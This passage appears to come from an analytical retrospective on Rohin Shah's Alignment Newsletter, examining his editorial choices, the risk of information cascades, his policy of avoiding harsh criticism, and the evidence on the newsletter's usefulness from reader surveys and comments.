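His entry in AN #149 on retraining robots for new tasks is much closer to an explanation. He asked readers to imagine a robot that passes a person on the right. Small changes to its path can't gradually move it to the left, because one of the paths in between runs straight into the person. Retraining a neural network also proceeds by small changes, so it is likely to fail when the behaviours between the old one and the new one are very bad. The paper's solution is to train first in a simulation without the penalty for collisions, so that the robot can switch sides, and then gradually bring the penalty back. Someone who read only the entry would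 understand both the problem and the proposed solution.

Shah made room for explanations by covering fewer articles. His views on alignment had settled soon after the first review, and by 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they fitted those views. He expected other researchers to choose quite different articles. He warned readers not to treat his choices as an evaluation of people's work, and said the newsletter was still a pretty good overview of the field, but not as good as it had been.

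About a month later, he described his editorial policy in AN #149 because a couple of readers asked him to clarify it. He summarized an article only if it contained an idea that was new to the newsletter, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for a plausible way it could help an alignment researcher. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. For work that was only relevant to alignment, he relied on quick judgments of how exciting a paper seemed, and he never summarized many good ones.

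The highlights were meant for most technical alignment researchers, so a paper full of practical tips on training systems with human feedback could be very important and still not be a highlight. Many researchers do not work with such systems and would not read it.

The narrower selection weakened the benefit Shah had put first in 2019, because researchers learn less about other subfields from an editor who favours work that fits his own views. He still tried to cover nearly all good work directly about alignment, which limited the loss, but readers probably missed more of the related research in machine learning.

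### The risk of information cascades

The only possible harm from the newsletter that Shah thought important enough to discuss in 2019 was an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because they see others hold it, without weighing the evidence themselves. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so if they all picked up the same belief from it, each might treat the others' agreement as further evidence.

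Shah was not too worried, because the newsletter covered so much that he doubted any single idea could spread widely through it. Some people would inevitably forget it. The possible exceptions were the big ideas he repeated often. The clearest example was his opposition to the approach to AI safety associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, but that approach was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. He would also have been surprised if established researchers adopted a big idea solely because their colleagues believed it, though they might give it too much weight.

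A commenter on the review thought the risk was very low, mainly because readers could see that the opinions were Shah's and differed from the papers'. Shah replied that readers of journalism also know who wrote what they are reading, and many still agree with it uncritically. He granted that those readers are mostly not experts, but he was concerned about researchers who might not be critical enough outside their own topics. The commenter also expected people in AI safety to be unusually alert to cascades. Shah agreed that this helped, but was not confident that it was enough.

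The commenter's argument doesn't account for the policy in AN #149. Shah usually left claims he thought were wrong out of his summaries, unless they were central points. The authors might accept every sentence of such a summary, but even with the opinion labeled, readers would not know which claims were missing or that Shah had left them out because he thought they were wrong.

Shah's first reason for not worrying about a cascade had also become weaker by 2021, though this doesn't show that one took place. He was covering fewer items, explaining them at greater length and choosing them partly based on his own views, so his favourite ideas had less competition for readers' attention. The commenter had suggested having two contributors write different opinions on the same paper, but by then Shah was writing most of the newsletter himself.

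Some readers argued with him. Under AN #56, one disputed his view that researchers would register experiments too similar to those they had already run, and asked why repeating an experiment would not be a useful check. Shah answered that rerunning the code will reproduce almost any machine learning result, which is little evidence that the theory holds elsewhere. But people who argue in comment sections are probably the least likely to accept his opinions uncritically, so exchanges like this are not very reassuring about other readers.

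### The rule against harsh criticism

Shah decided at the outset not to strongly criticize particular pieces of research in the public newsletter, because he thought such criticism was often too harsh or based on a misunderstanding. When he had a negative impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to the authors would improve it. He expected this to be true for any summarizer, because authors understand more about why their approach might work than they manage to write down. He also wanted to avoid alienating people, and to give space to views he disagreed with as a precaution against cascades.

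The 90% figure is a prediction, and Shah published no record of his impressions before and after such conversations. His impressions might have improved because the authors had good answers, or because it is harder to think badly of someone's work after a friendly talk. Either way, if he could predict that an impression would improve, he had reason to distrust it. By 2021 he often let authors comment on his summaries and opinions, and they were usually happy overall, with a few specific complaints.

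Shah admitted that the rule made him more likely to say something false by accident or leave readers with a wrong impression, since he was not writing everything he believed. It also kept disagreements out of the newsletter, although he considered them one of the main ways that research advances. He accepted this because he could argue elsewhere, on the Alignment Forum, in private messages, in person, or in the edition that only CHAI received. Most subscribers would have seen little of that. He thought a newsletter with more arguments would probably attract more readers, but did not know whether that would be good.

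One commenter found Shah's rule of avoiding strong negative opinions sensible, but felt less urgency to correct him when he followed it. The rule may therefore have reduced feedback that was already scarce. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, Shah got a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, and he gave this lack of feedback as the main reason he was so unsure of the newsletter's benefits.

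### The reader surveys of 2019 and 2021

Shah tried to get more feedback with a three-minute survey in April 2019, but he does not seem to have published the results, and he did not mention any in his 2021 review. AN #53 and AN #54 have no comments on LessWrong, and the comments under AN #55 and AN #56 are about regulation, politics and research methods. AN #55 announces an improvement, Robert Miles's offer to record the newsletter as a podcast, but Shah did not connect it to the survey. One reader's answer is public only because that reader copied it into the comments on the first review.

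The April 2021 survey received 66 responses, including at least one duplicate. Readers rated the newsletter and its parts as "Useless", "Meh", "Fairly useful", "Keep doing this" or "This is amazing!", and Shah converted these ratings to numbers from 1 to 5.

| What readers rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Newsletter overall | 4.47 |
| Regular summaries | 4.27 |
| Highlights | 4.02 |
| Opinions | 3.95 |
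| Source of interesting things to read | 3.91 |
| Long summaries, with a full issue on one topic | 3.88 |

Fewer than 3% of the 2,443 subscribers responded. Based on the names some respondents gave, Shah thought that people in the field were quite a bit more likely to answer than typical readers. People who like a newsletter are also more likely to fill in its survey, so the 4.47 is probably higher than the average subscriber would have given.

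Shah suggested that the overall score was high because readers subscribe if they value just one or two parts of the newsletter, and these parts differ from person to person. The low score for long summaries surprised him, because people had told him unprompted that they especially liked those summaries. He planned to write fewer of them, but after a reader objected, he clarified that he would still write one on a subject such as "bio anchors", a method of forecasting advanced AI by comparison with biology.

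The bottom four scores are too close to rank confidently. Opinions would have tied with long summaries if five people had rated them one point lower. The gap between regular summaries and opinions is larger, and closing it would have taken about 21 people each changing a rating by one point.

The lower score for opinions does not refute Shah's claim that they were the key feature. He had argued that they help less involved readers judge the importance of a result, but the survey over-represented people in the field, who probably need that help less. The summaries also contained more of the explanation than they had in 2019. A rating of how much people like each part does not show what they would lose without it, since a reader might enjoy the summaries more and still rely on an opinion to avoid being misled by a summary. But the survey does not support the claim either. Separate ratings for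 people outside the field would have been a better test, though Shah did not publish them.

In their written answers, readers most often said that the newsletter helped them keep up with the field, especially with articles not on the Alignment Forum. This is the best evidence from readers that the newsletter was still providing the benefit Shah had put first. Readers had spent about 5.5 hours in total answering the survey. Shah thought its lessons were probably worth 5–10 hours, but called the comparison "close".

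### Comments from readers

The comments on the first review are mostly favourable. One reader did not know how they would find all the relevant new papers and posts without the newsletter. A college student was gradually building up knowledge by looking up whatever they did not understand in the summaries, much as Shah hoped newcomers would. A self-described layperson found it useful to see where the papers' views differed from those in the newsletter, which somewhat supports Shah's case for opinions. These readers are unlikely to be typical, since they were interested enough to read and answer a long post about a newsletter.

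Authors could also benefit, though Shah's list did not include them. AN #56 linked to a post by Charlie Steiner without summarizing it. Steiner commented that he had little idea whether people found his recent posts useful, and Shah explained that the post had seemed to repeat earlier work. Steiner called this "really useful feedback" and concluded that he needed to make clearer what was new in his posts.

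Such exchanges were rare under ordinary issues in the second year. AN #74, which Shah posted on LessWrong in November 2019, drew no comments. AN #73 also drew none, and AN #75 drew one. AN #94, from April 2020, has no comments and a score of 11 from readers' votes. This is weak evidence that people found these issues useless, because, as one reader pointed out in 2019, many people read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and those who did see it might not care about the particular paper.

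### Evidence from outside the newsletter

Other researchers used newsletter summaries as data. The dataset of alignment writing behind *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) includes 420 entries from "a popular AI alignment research newsletter", probably Shah's. This suggests the summaries were a useful record of the field, but it isn't evidence that people learned from them.

A survey from the summer of 2022, *Quick survey on AI alignment resources*, is more informative. It was open to people who worked on alignment or were interested in it. The organizer, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, had other people promote the survey so that respondents would not know who was behind it. Respondents selected from a list of 24 resources those they had spent more than 30 minutes on, and rated the usefulness of each from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The organizer then multiplied each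 resource's average rating by the number of people who had used it to get its total usefulness.

| Respondents | Newsletter's total usefulness | Rank by total | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 117 | 5th | 2.5 or lower |
| People trying to enter the field | 76 | 2nd | Not given |
| People working on technical alignment problems | 42 | 4th | 2.6 |
| People paid to do technical alignment research | 19 or lower | 6th or lower | 3.2 |

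The newsletter's ratings added up to 117 and averaged no more than 2.5, so at least 46 of the 99 people who rated resources had used it. But Shah had advertised the survey in AN #172, which probably brought in more of his own readers and inflated the totals.

Paid researchers rated the newsletter higher on average than any other group did, and the only resource they rated above it was AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers work on research projects. This fits Shah's view that the newsletter was most valuable to people in the field, but the figures imply that at most six paid researchers rated it. When paid researchers estimated how likely they were to recommend each resource to their peers, the newsletter tied for third with an average of 3.0, where 3 meant a 60–80% chance. It was not among their top five recommendations for newcomers, even though people trying to enter the field gave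 it the second-highest total usefulness of any resource.
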